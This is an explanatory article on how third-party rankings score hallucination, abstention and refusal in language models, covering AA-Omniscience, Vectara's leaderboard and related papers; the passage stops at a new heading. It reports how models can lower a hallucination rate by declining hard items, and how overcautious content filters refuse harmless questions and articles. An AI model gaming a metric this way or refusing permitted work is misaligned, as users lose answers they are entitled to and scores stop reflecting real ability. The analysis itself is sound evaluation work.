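# How reliable are third-party rankings of hallucination and abstention in language models?

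## What hallucination, abstention and refusal mean, and who ranks models on them

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, following patterns learned from a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. The text tends to read well whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as true but that is either false or not supported by the document the model had to work from.

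A model can also decline to answer. Abstention means declining because the model lacks the knowledge or because the question has no answer. Refusal means declining for any reason, including a safety rule that bars the topic. Several organisations test models for hallucination, abstention and refusal, and publish rankings meant to help companies choose a model.

### One question and one document

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) illustrate its marking in *AA-Omniscience* with a question about coal coke, a fuel made by baking bituminous coal. The model must state how much heat a short ton of coal coke gives off, in million British thermal units, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. The question is closed-book, meaning that the model must answer from memory, without documents or search.

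A model that answers "28.0" gives a false answer from memory. A model abstains if it says it isn't certain of the value without checking a reliable table. An answer of "25" is right but not precise enough, and Jackson and colleagues mark it as partially correct.

The model might also refuse to answer because a safety filter misclassifies a question about burning fuel as one about arson. That refusal wouldn't show whether the model knew the figure. Or the model might hedge, saying it doesn't know but the value could be 24.8 or 28.0. Jackson and colleagues cover a case like this in their marking instructions. Asked who devised a well-known philosophical thought experiment, a model says it doesn't know and then offers two names, one of them correct. They grade that response "not attempted", as they do a refusal, an empty response or a request for more context. An honest admission of ignorance,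 a mistaken safety refusal and a hedged guess can therefore all get the same grade.

A summary is faithful if it agrees with the document it summarises, even if the document is wrong. For example, if a document says that coal coke gives off 28.0 million British thermal units per short ton, when the correct figure is 24.8, a summary that repeats 28.0 is faithful. A summary that miscopies the figure as 20.8 is unfaithful, and so is one that corrects it to 24.8 without noting the change.

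That last verdict follows from the definition, though it looks odd. In a starker example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a summary that calls water odourless is a hallucination if the passage states that water has a smell. Bao, Li and colleagues accept that a reader may welcome such a correction, and they have a separate label, "benign", for statements that the passage doesn't support but common knowledge does.

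### Hallucination against what?

The coke example involves two reference points, the world and the document. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) add a third, the model's training data, and argue that the field has confused factuality with hallucination. They define factuality as correctness judged against an established outside source, and hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or the text that the user supplied. Under their definition, a false statement is not a hallucination if the training data contained the same falsehood.

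| What the model writes | True of the world? | Supported by the document? | Hallucination for Bang and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory: 28.0 | No | No document supplied | Only if it departs from the training data |
| Summary: 28.0 | No | Yes | No |
| Summary: 20.8 | No | No | Yes |
| Summary: 24.8 | Yes | No | Yes |

Definitions of hallucination differ on whether a faithful summary of a false document counts as one. It does for anyone who checks statements against the world, but not for Bang and colleagues or for a ranker that checks the summary only against the document.

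They argue that it helps to measure hallucination and factuality separately because the two problems need different fixes. Teaching a model to abstain when it is unsure reduces hallucination but adds nothing to what it knows, while giving it a search tool improves factuality. They also point out that the truth can be disputed or can change over time, which makes it hard to set an external standard.

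Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so Bang and colleagues draw their questions from Wikipedia and assume that most advanced models have trained on it. The assumption is reasonable, but it limits the test to that kind of material. And an engineer who relies on the wrong heating value has the same problem whether the error originated in the model or on a web page it trained on.

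Jackson and colleagues explicitly take the opposite view. They measure answers against authoritative sources rather than training data or input, but still call one of their figures a "hallucination rate", which Bang and colleagues would call a factuality measure. More specific terms also differ between papers. An "extrinsic" hallucination departs from the training data in *HalluLens*, but in *FaithBench* it is a statement that is neither supported by the passage nor factual.

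A recent survey, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), offers a workable compromise. It defines a hallucination as content that lacks support under the task's stated reference frame, so whoever sets the task has to state one. The frame determines what missing evidence means. An answer that has to rest on a supplied document fails if the document contains no evidence for it, but when the question is about the world at large, failing to find a source doesn't show that the claim is false. The survey also separates hallucination from deception, which requires evidence that the model was concealing or misrepresenting something to achieve a goal. A wrong answer alone isn't evidence of that, so a hallucination score doesn't measure intent.

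### How a ranking is made

Every ranking of this kind goes through roughly the same steps.

1. The ranker collects questions or documents. A benchmark is a curated set of test items, and the ways of curating one vary a good deal. Jackson and colleagues had a software agent write questions from authoritative publications. For the closed-book part of Google's FACTS suite, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, started from questions that reflect what many users want to know, then kept only those that five freely downloadable models all got wrong. Rankers usually hold back some or all of the items. Once test questions or answers get into a model's training data, which is known as contamination, a good score may show only that the model has seen the test. Bang and colleagues instead generate a fresh set of 5,000 questions at each evaluation.

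2. The ranker writes instructions for the model. In AA-Omniscience they say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Vectara, which ranks models on summarising, tells them to use only the passage and supplies a fixed sentence for text that they cannot summarise. Such wording invites abstention. A model in an office, where nobody has given it that instruction, may guess more often than its score suggests.

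3. The ranker settles the answer key, the reference answers against which it will mark responses. In the closed-book part of FACTS, three human annotators checked each question and answer. A summary has no key in this sense, and the source document takes its place.

4. A grader marks the responses. The grader is normally another model, since a full run produces thousands of responses for every model tested. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* names GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as the current grader for AA-Omniscience. Vectara uses its own detector, which gives each summary a score between 0 and 1 and flags anything below 0.5 as a hallucination.

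5. A formula turns the marks into a score. Suppose that a model faces 100 questions, gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. The wrong answers make up 20% of all the questions, 29% of the answers it gave, and 40% of the questions it failed to get right. A ranker could defend any of the three as an error rate, and Artificial Analysis uses the last.

6. The ranker publishes a table and adds new models as they come out. The table may have several columns, each with its own winner. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score (correct minus wrong answers, per hundred questions), while Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate.

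Abstention is easiest to overlook in steps 4 and 5. Under simple accuracy, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can never lower a model's score. Bang and colleagues therefore have their grader decide whether a response is an abstention before it checks correctness. They also ask about things that don't exist, such as an invented animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, where the only good response is to abstain. The "hedging rate" in the FACTS tables is the share of questions that the model did not attempt, although the name suggests a count of hedged guesses.

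### Who publishes the rankings

Artificial Analysis, based in San Francisco, describes itself as "the independent benchmarking company for AI" and has tested more than 500 models on ability, speed and cost. AA-Omniscience is its test of closed-book knowledge. The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering.

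Vectara sells software that answers questions from a customer's documents, along with tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. It has run its Hallucination Leaderboard since 2023, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* by Tamber, Bao and colleagues. To test faithfulness, Vectara has models summarise more than 7,700 articles and reports the share of summaries that its hallucination detector flags.

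Google DeepMind and other parts of Google built FACTS, which averages scores on four tests: closed-book questions, questions about images, questions that need a web search, and long answers based on a document. Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns, runs the evaluations. Google also made a smaller closed-book test, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), by cleaning up an earlier OpenAI benchmark.

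The rest are academic benchmarks, though companies help produce some of them. *HalluLens* appeared at a leading computational linguistics conference. Bang and colleagues, who wrote it, work at Meta, which develops the Llama models, and at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They include Vectara's leaderboard among the tests they recommend for faithfulness. *FaithBench* was written by Vectara staff and university researchers.

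### What "third-party" promises

A third-party ranker is an organisation that tests and ranks models it did not build. The term implies only that the ranker has no model of its own to favour. Artificial Analysis is a third party for the models in its AA-Omniscience table. Google is not a third party when it ranks Gemini, and it is a competitor when it ranks a model from OpenAI.

Some developers have published rankings in which their own models came first. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the launch table from Cheng and colleagues, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led the one from Haas and colleagues. Among the 13 models in Bang and colleagues' short-answer test, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate, with another Llama model as the grader. None of this proves favouritism. Gemini 3 Pro may have known more, and OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the most correct answers in the Meta test. But a reader cannot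 tell from the table whether a model came first through skill or because its developer ran the test, and a third-party ranker at least removes that doubt.

A third-party ranker isn't necessarily fully independent of the companies it ranks, because it may rely on their tools. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the original AA-Omniscience questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the phrasing could favor models from the same family. The ranker may also have investors, customers or products of its own, as Vectara does. Third-party rankings can still contain errors in the answer key or the grading. Keeping the questions secret protects the test from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking much of the marking.

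### Reliability and validity

Two older ideas from the science of measurement help to sort these worries.

A ranking is reliable if measuring the same thing again gives the same result. Measuring again can mean using another run of the same model, another grader, or another sample of questions from the same fields. Bang and colleagues designed their benchmark with the requirement that scores vary less between runs of one model than between models. Their short-answer test uses new questions each time, which could have made scores unstable, but the standard deviation over three runs averaged about one percentage point. A half-point gap between two models on such a test would be too small to be meaningful, unlike a ten-point gap.

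A benchmark score is valid if it measures what it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, describes validity as how far a score supports claims about the thing it is supposed to represent. Where that support is weak, a high score can be irrelevant or misleading. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself, so that a good score on mathematics problems is treated as an ability to reason mathematically. A buyer may make the same mistake by assuming that a low "hallucination rate" on a few thousand exam questions will hold for their own use.

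A score can be reliable without being valid. If the grader consistently applies the rule that counts safety refusals together with admissions of ignorance, the score will be the same on every run. But it will be a poor measure of how well a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, because an overcautious safety filter would move the score in the same direction as better recognition would. A score can't be valid without being reliable, however. If a second run swaps the models in first and second place, their order is no evidence about hallucination, even if the questions were well chosen.

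## Scoring wrong answers against admissions of ignorance

AA-Omniscience deducts a point for every wrong answer and nothing for an admission of ignorance. Most tests of language models have no such penalty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep making things up partly because the tests developers care about reward guessing. Jackson and colleagues cite that argument to justify AA-Omniscience's scoring.

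### Why marking without penalties rewards guessing

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Guessing has the higher average score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that know the same things. The one that always guesses scores higher than the one that admits when it is unsure and never hallucinates.

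They then looked at ten widely used benchmarks, nine of which mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade responses on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

Better training data wouldn't remove the incentive to guess, because every model has gaps in its knowledge. A fact that appears only once in the training data, such as the birthday of a little-known person, follows no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training can teach the model to abstain on such questions, but its accuracy will then fall.

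Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, and they give an example from the company. On SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but abstaining earns no credit when models are scored on accuracy.

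They also ran an experiment on the same questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. This check reduced the number of wrong answers in all four models, but also the number of right ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with one point deducted for each wrong answer rose from 5 to 28 per hundred questions. Both measures moved in the same directions for the other three models, so a developer would adopt the check if they penalised wrong answers but reject it if they looked only at accuracy.

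The experiment shows that the marking scheme can determine which version of a model looks better, but not how much of the hallucination in real products comes from developers trying to raise accuracy scores. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, supports penalties for wrong answers but notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved abstention through training without waiting for the main benchmarks to change. This complicates the argument for penalties, because marking schemes are evidently one influence among several.

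### How sure a model should be before it answers

The size of the penalty determines when a guess is worth making. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is right, and let a wrong answer cost *k* points. A right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero. The expected score from answering is then

*q* − *k*(1 − *q*),

which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
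|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| ½ | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, while the *Nature* version has the correct value of 3. Ravikumar traces the threshold rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

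No single threshold suits every use. Kalai and colleagues make this point about a net score that uses the same marks as AA-Omniscience, though they think a 50% threshold is arguably better than the usual 0%. The choice can change which model ranks first. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024, adding penalties for wrong answers. GPT-4o had the second-highest accuracy but came sixth when each wrong answer lost a point. When the penalty rose to two points, OpenAI's o1-preview dropped from first place to fifth, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions, came first. How heavily to penalize errors depends on how much they harm the buyer, which a ranker can't know.

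A model also needs the size of the penalty to apply the 50% rule, and the published AA-Omniscience prompt doesn't include it. The prompt gives the topic and instructs the model to provide only the answer, or to admit when it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer." A model that declines at 60% confidence and one that answers at 20% could both be following that instruction.

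Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the marking scheme in the question, which they call an open rubric. In their experiment, without the consistency check and under a one-point penalty, including the scoring in the prompt raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, but Gemini 3 Pro's only from 43 to 46. The prompt without the scoring did not encourage abstention at all, so the AA-Omniscience prompt probably falls between the two. Some of the differences between models in the AA-Omniscience table may still reflect how they interpret a vague instruction. However, people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it has to be, and Kalai and colleagues concede that a test with no stated threshold is closer to ordinary use.

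### How Artificial Analysis builds the questions

Jackson and colleagues chose six broad domains, which account for 44% of US wages, and divided them into 42 topics. For each topic they gathered the most recent versions they could find of authoritative texts, such as official software documentation. The GPT-5 agent worked from those texts, and people only reviewed and validated the results.

The agent had to meet four requirements. Each question should be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer, have a single correct answer, and test knowledge of the subject rather than of one particular document. The answer should be short and exact, such as a name, date or number.

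One draft question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have done so, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020. Another draft asked what error appears "in the example of super.prop", which makes sense only to someone looking at the source page. The agent revised it to ask which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop. Some drafts could not be fixed, and the agent dropped one that asked when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed.

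Jackson and colleagues also tried each question on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. This makes it easier to tell strong models apart, but a model that gets 40% of these questions wrong won't necessarily get 40% of an office's everyday questions wrong. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries.

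The original set had 6,000 questions, twice as many as the current version 1.1, and Artificial Analysis warns against directly comparing scores across the two versions. The 2025 figures below are therefore out of date, but they still show how the scoring works.

### Four grades and three formulas

The grading model gives each response one of four grades.

- **Correct** means that the response matches the reference answer or is equivalent to it. A misspelt name can still pass.
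- **Partially correct** means that the response is accurate but at the wrong level of detail.
- **Incorrect** means that the response contradicts the reference answer or differs from it in meaning. Version numbers must match exactly, so "1.5" is incorrect when the answer is NumPy 1.5.0.
- **Not attempted** covers every kind of non-answer, whether an honest admission of ignorance or a safety refusal.

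The grading model can misapply these rules, but the formulas take its grades as given. Writing *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the number of responses in each group, in the order of the list, Jackson and colleagues define three figures:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Partial answers and abstentions have the same effect in all three. A nearly right answer earns exactly as much as silence.

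The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model failed to get right. Multiplying it by their share of the test gives wrong answers as a share of all questions:

wrong share = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

Since the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, it follows that, with everything written as a fraction,

net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

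Any two of accuracy, net score and hallucination rate therefore determine the third. On the current table, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, the highest accuracy at 79% and the highest net score at 67. The 12-point difference means that it got about 12% of the questions wrong. Since it did not answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate must be about 12/21, or 57%.

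Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort ties with Gemini 4 Argon at high effort for the lowest hallucination rate on the table, 4%, so its wrong answers can't be much more than 4% of all questions. But Fable 5.2, at different effort settings, has the three highest net scores, from 67 down to 64. Carbon makes so few errors that its net score would be above 64 if its accuracy were much higher than two-thirds. Fable 5.2 therefore gives at least a dozen more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon. It also gives about 12 wrong answers per hundred, compared with one or two from Carbon if Carbon's accuracy is close to that limit. This difference in wrong answers is much smaller than the difference between their hallucination rates, 57% and 4%, would suggest.

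### What "88%" and "91%" meant in 2025

Google's Gemini 3 Pro topped the original table soon after the benchmark's launch in November 2025. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an accuracy of 53%, a hallucination rate of 88% and a net score of 13.

Gemini 3 Pro's 88% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, though a reader could easily take it as the share of all its answers that were false. Out of 100 questions, the model got about 53 right. It gave wrong answers to 88% of the other 47, or about 41. About 94 of its answers were therefore plainly right or wrong, and 44% of those were wrong.

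Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 26%. Out of every 100 questions, it got 16 right and answered about 22 wrong, which is 26% of the 84 it did not get right. Its error share was therefore about 22 out of 38 answers, or 58%. When Haiku answered, it was more likely to be wrong than Gemini 3 Pro, even though its hallucination rate was less than a third of Gemini's.

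The table applies the same calculation to other models from that period. The first two columns of figures come from Jackson and colleagues and from The Decoder, and the rest are calculated using the formulas.

| Model (2025, original questions) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers | Net score, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% | 44% | 12 |
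| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |

Rounding explains why Gemini 3 Pro comes out at 12 here and not at the published 13. The ends of the table are the surprising part. Haiku has the best hallucination rate of the five and the worst error share, and Gemini 3 Pro has the reverse. By the 50% rule, Haiku would even have done better to stay silent throughout. Its answers were right only 42% of the time, so answering left it with a net score of about −6 when declining every question would have earned zero. (Jackson and colleagues, in their launch announcement, give Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another. At 28% the error share would be 60%.)

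A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) reported that Google's new, cheaper model had the highest accuracy of any model the firm had tested and a hallucination rate of 91%, the figure that made the news. An Artificial Analysis results page from early 2026 puts that accuracy at 54%. The model therefore got about 42% of all the questions wrong, and about 44% of the answers it gave, so reading 91% as the share of false answers overstates that share by about a factor of two.

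Some headlines could lead readers into that mistake, most clearly TechPlugged's *Gemini 3 Flash’s 91% Hallucination Rate Makes Trustworthy Answers Impossible*, although the article explains that 91% isn't the share of answers that were wrong. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* made the same clarification and called the distinction "subtle but important". VICE's *Google’s Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* also explained it, quoting the definition from Artificial Analysis and noting that the same model was also the most accurate. These outlets deserve credit for the explanation, since the name "hallucination rate" doesn't make the distinction clear.

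Even careful explanations tended to contain errors. The Decoder rightly said that a high hallucination rate indicates overconfidence, not ignorance, but defined the rate as the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts", which would always be 100%. TechRadar later said the test covered cases with no correct answer in the training data or no definitive public source. But every AA-Omniscience question has a reference answer from a published source, and nobody outside the developer can say whether that answer was in a model's training data.

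The 91% is a share of the questions the model failed to get right, so it also doesn't quite support the usual reading, that the model makes something up 91% of the time when it doesn't know the answer. Some of those failures will be made-up answers, but others will come from something false that the model had learned, which gave it no reason to abstain. The denominator also excludes lucky guesses, because they count as correct.

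Checking the three figures against one another can reveal reporting errors. The Decoder attributed an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% to GPT-5.1 (high). Those figures imply a net score of −10, yet the same article lists GPT-5.1 among the four models with positive scores. Jackson and colleagues give these numbers for the older GPT-5 (high). The early 2026 page from Artificial Analysis lists Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%, compared with 48% at launch. If the model had given no wrong answers, its net score would have equaled its accuracy, which was 36%, but its launch score was 4.8. The zero is more likely to be a missing value than a measurement.

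### Models that hardly answer

A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have an accuracy of 0%, a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. At launch, that net score would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but respond that no model behaved that way. The highest refusal rate was 58%, and every other model attempted at least 65% of the questions. They also suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25, while the program that always replied "I don't know" would still score 0.

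There is a case for ranking the silent program fourth, since only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, a source that is usually wrong is worse than no source. Ravikumar argues more generally that a table with a silent program at the top may be correct as a matter of decision theory but contains no information about ability. The problem also shrinks as models improve, because the leading score has risen from 4.8 to 67 while a silent program still scores zero.

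The hallucination rate can't be defended this way, because the silent program would have a perfect score on it however good its competitors became. Something close to this has happened. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the original questions, 1%, on Jackson and colleagues' results page. It is a small model, with about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Another small model had the next lowest rate, 12%. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest net score, 44, wasn't among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates.

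A model of that size can store few specialised facts, and Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with size. MiniCPM5-1B almost certainly got its 1% hallucination rate by declining nearly everything. That may be sensible for such a small model, and it is much better than inventing answers. But a buyer who sorted the table by hallucination rate would have seen a model of little use on these subjects ranked first. In the current version of the table, LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, is third at 8%, behind Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

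### When a right answer lowers the score

The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model learns something, because its denominator excludes right answers. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79 questions out of 100 right and 12 wrong, and either abstained or was partly right on the other 9, so its rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it learned one of the facts on which it used to abstain and nothing else changed, it would have 80 right answers and still 12 wrong ones, and its rate would rise to 12/20, or 60%.

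This happens whenever a right answer replaces an abstention and the model has at least one wrong answer. It doesn't happen when a right answer replaces a wrong one, which would take Fable 5.2 from 12/21 to 11/20, or 55%. The net score rises appropriately in both cases, by one point in the first and two in the second.

The quirk would be harmless if the rate were only a number on its own chart. But it also feeds into the Intelligence Index, the overall score by which Artificial Analysis ranks models. In version 5.0.1 of the Index, Artificial Analysis leaves out the net score and uses its ingredients separately. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. With *A* for accuracy and *w* for wrong answers as a share of all questions, AA-Omniscience contributes

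10*A* + 5 × (1 − *w*/(1 − *A*))

points to an Index that runs to 100.

For Fable 5.2, one more right answer per hundred questions adds 0.10 points through accuracy, but the resulting rise in the hallucination rate from 57% to 60% subtracts 0.14. The total falls by about 0.04, although the model has only improved.

Artificial Analysis doesn't publish a condition for when this happens, but one follows from the formula. If *A* increases while *w* stays fixed, the contribution changes at a rate of 10 − 5*w*/(1 − *A*)². That is negative when

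*w* > 2(1 − *A*)².

For Fable 5.2, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.21², or about 0.088, and the wrong share is about 0.12. The published figures are rounded, but the condition holds for any values consistent with them. The condition is equivalent to a hallucination rate more than twice the share of questions not answered correctly. A rate can't exceed 100%, so the problem affects only models that get more than half the questions right. No model did when the benchmark launched. Gemini 3 Pro, with 53% correct and a hallucination rate of 88%, came close to meeting the condition, which would have required a rate above 94%.

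The same formula implies a threshold for guessing, which varies from model to model, unlike the net score's 50%. A guess raises the expected total only if its chance of being right is greater than 1/(1 + 2(1 − *A*) − *H*), where *H* is the hallucination rate. The threshold is 41% for a model with Haiku's 2025 figures and 67% for one that gets half the questions right and half of the rest wrong. For Fable 5.2, even replacing an abstention with an answer that is certain to be right would slightly lower the total. At a given hallucination rate, the formula discourages guessing more in models that know more, and it is hard to see why a ranking should do that.

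Fable 5.2 could gain only about 0.06 Index points even if it withheld the ideal number of right answers, so no developer would train a model to do that. The weights matter more for low-scoring models. A model that declined every question would still score 5 of the 15 available points, slightly more than the 4.85 that GPT-5 (high) would score with its 2025 figures of 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate.

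### Why the rate is still worth publishing

The hallucination rate is still worth reporting, because accuracy alone can miss a large change in behaviour. The early 2026 results page from Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 3 Pro at 56% accuracy and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 55%. But The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reported that the hallucination rate had fallen by 38 percentage points, which takes it from 88% to about 50%. Wrong answers fell from about 39 per hundred questions to about 23, because the newer model more often declined to answer when it would have been wrong.

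The net score would also have reflected that improvement, but not its cause, because a model can raise its net score either by learning more facts or by making fewer bad guesses. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tend to have higher accuracy but don't consistently have lower hallucination rates, so a developer can't expect to fix overconfidence by building a larger model. Models that behave very differently can also get the same net score. A model that gets half the questions right and half wrong scores zero, as does one that never answers, but the first has a hallucination rate of 100% and the second has a rate of 0%.

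The distinction matters to a company that connects a model to a search engine or a document store, because the model may not need to remember much but does need to recognise when to look something up. Jackson and colleagues suggest Claude 4.5 Haiku for this work because of its low rate. The suggestion is plausible, but their test gives models no tools, so it can't show whether a model that admits ignorance would go on to run the right search.

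The rate is easiest to interpret when comparing models of similar accuracy, because the model with the lower rate then gives fewer wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues, for example, call Haiku more reliable than gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that had about the same accuracy but guessed far more often. When accuracy differs widely, as it does between Haiku and Gemini 3 Pro, the model with the lower rate may be the one whose answers are more often false. Artificial Analysis could prevent most of the confusion by printing the shares of right, wrong, partial and unattempted answers side by side, so that readers could calculate whichever error rate they needed.

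## Scoring faithfulness to a supplied document

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can answer from memory, but many companies prefer not to rely on that memory. They use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages to answer from. The model can still contradict the passages or add details they don't contain. Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard measures how often models do this when summarising a single article.

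Vectara tests summaries because anyone can compare a summary with its source without knowing what the model learned in training, according to Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, an August 2025 copy of Vectara's project page. Vectara also argues that a model in a RAG system is in effect summarising search results. This is roughly right, but search results can conflict with each other or leave the user's question unanswered, and summarising one article tests neither situation.

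### From an article to a hallucination rate

The current test set has 7,731 articles in ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and sport. The longest have 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Vectara classes 3,792 of the articles as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. The low-complexity articles include a news feature by a writer who has panic attacks, and the high-complexity ones include a technical manual's explanation of which pins on a chip control how it starts up. Vectara keeps the set private so that models don't become good at only these articles, according to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a page about the project by the software agency DEV.co.

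Each model receives an article and instructions to write a concise, factual summary of it. The model must not infer anything or use its own knowledge, and the summary must not exceed 20% of the article's length. If the text is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient, the model should reply only "I am unable to summarize this text."

Vectara's detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then scores each summary against its article. The cut-off of 0.5 turns the score into a yes-or-no verdict, so a summary that scores 0.49 counts the same as one that scores 0.01, while one that scores 0.51 counts as fully faithful.

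Vectara calculates two figures from the results:

- hallucination rate = flagged summaries / summaries produced
- answer rate = summaries produced / articles supplied

The first results for this set date from November 2025, just after the release of Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had rates not much higher. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, which put it outside the best 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b were all above 10%. Vectara has kept adding to the leaderboard, and DEV.co lists an update in May 2026, so the current rankings may differ.

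The models above 10% are all "thinking" models, which can work through a problem in writing before they answer. They may hallucinate more because they are more inclined to draw conclusions from an article, which the instructions forbid, but Vectara's figures don't test that explanation. The figures also show that models hallucinate more on complex articles and, in general, on longer ones.

### What a model gains by declining

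The hallucination rate covers only the summaries a model produces, so a model can lower its rate by declining articles it would have got wrong. Suppose a model receives 1,000 articles. It hallucinates on 4% of 950 of them, which gives 38 bad summaries, and it gets 40 of the other 50, which are very hard, wrong. Its hallucination rate is 7.8% if it summarizes all 1,000 articles and 4% if it declines the 50 hard ones.

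| | Summaries produced | Hallucinated | Hallucination rate | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts every article | 1,000 | 78 | 7.8% | 100% |
| Declines the 50 hard ones | 950 | 38 | 4.0% | 95% |

The model in the example has nearly halved its hallucination rate without getting any better at summarising. Vectara acknowledges that a model could lower its rate this way and publishes the answer rate so that readers can spot it. Its launch chart of the 25 best models included only those with an answer rate of at least 95%, a threshold the example model would just meet.

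An answer rate of 95% may look reassuringly high, but the missing 5% can matter a great deal when the leading models have rates of only 3% or 4%. If *h* is the hallucination rate and *r* the answer rate, then the rate the model would have had on the full set lies somewhere between

*rh* and *rh* + (1 − *r*).

The lower limit assumes that the model would have summarised every declined article faithfully, and the upper limit assumes that it would have hallucinated on all of them. With *h* at 4% and *r* at 95%, the range is 3.8% to 8.8%.

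The answer rate also doesn't show why summaries are missing. A model that correctly declines to summarise garbled text gets the same mark as one that gives up on a difficult contract. In Vectara's older test, some models' content filters rejected harmless news stories because they contained trigger words. A buyer would want to know which of these had happened.

The older test guarded better against selective declining. Vectara gave each model 1,000 short documents but scored every model on the same 831, the ones they had all summarised. Declining a hard document removed it from every model's score, so it gave no advantage. However, one overcautious model could make the whole test easier, and the rule would have left fewer documents to score as the number of models grew.

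### Copying and very short summaries

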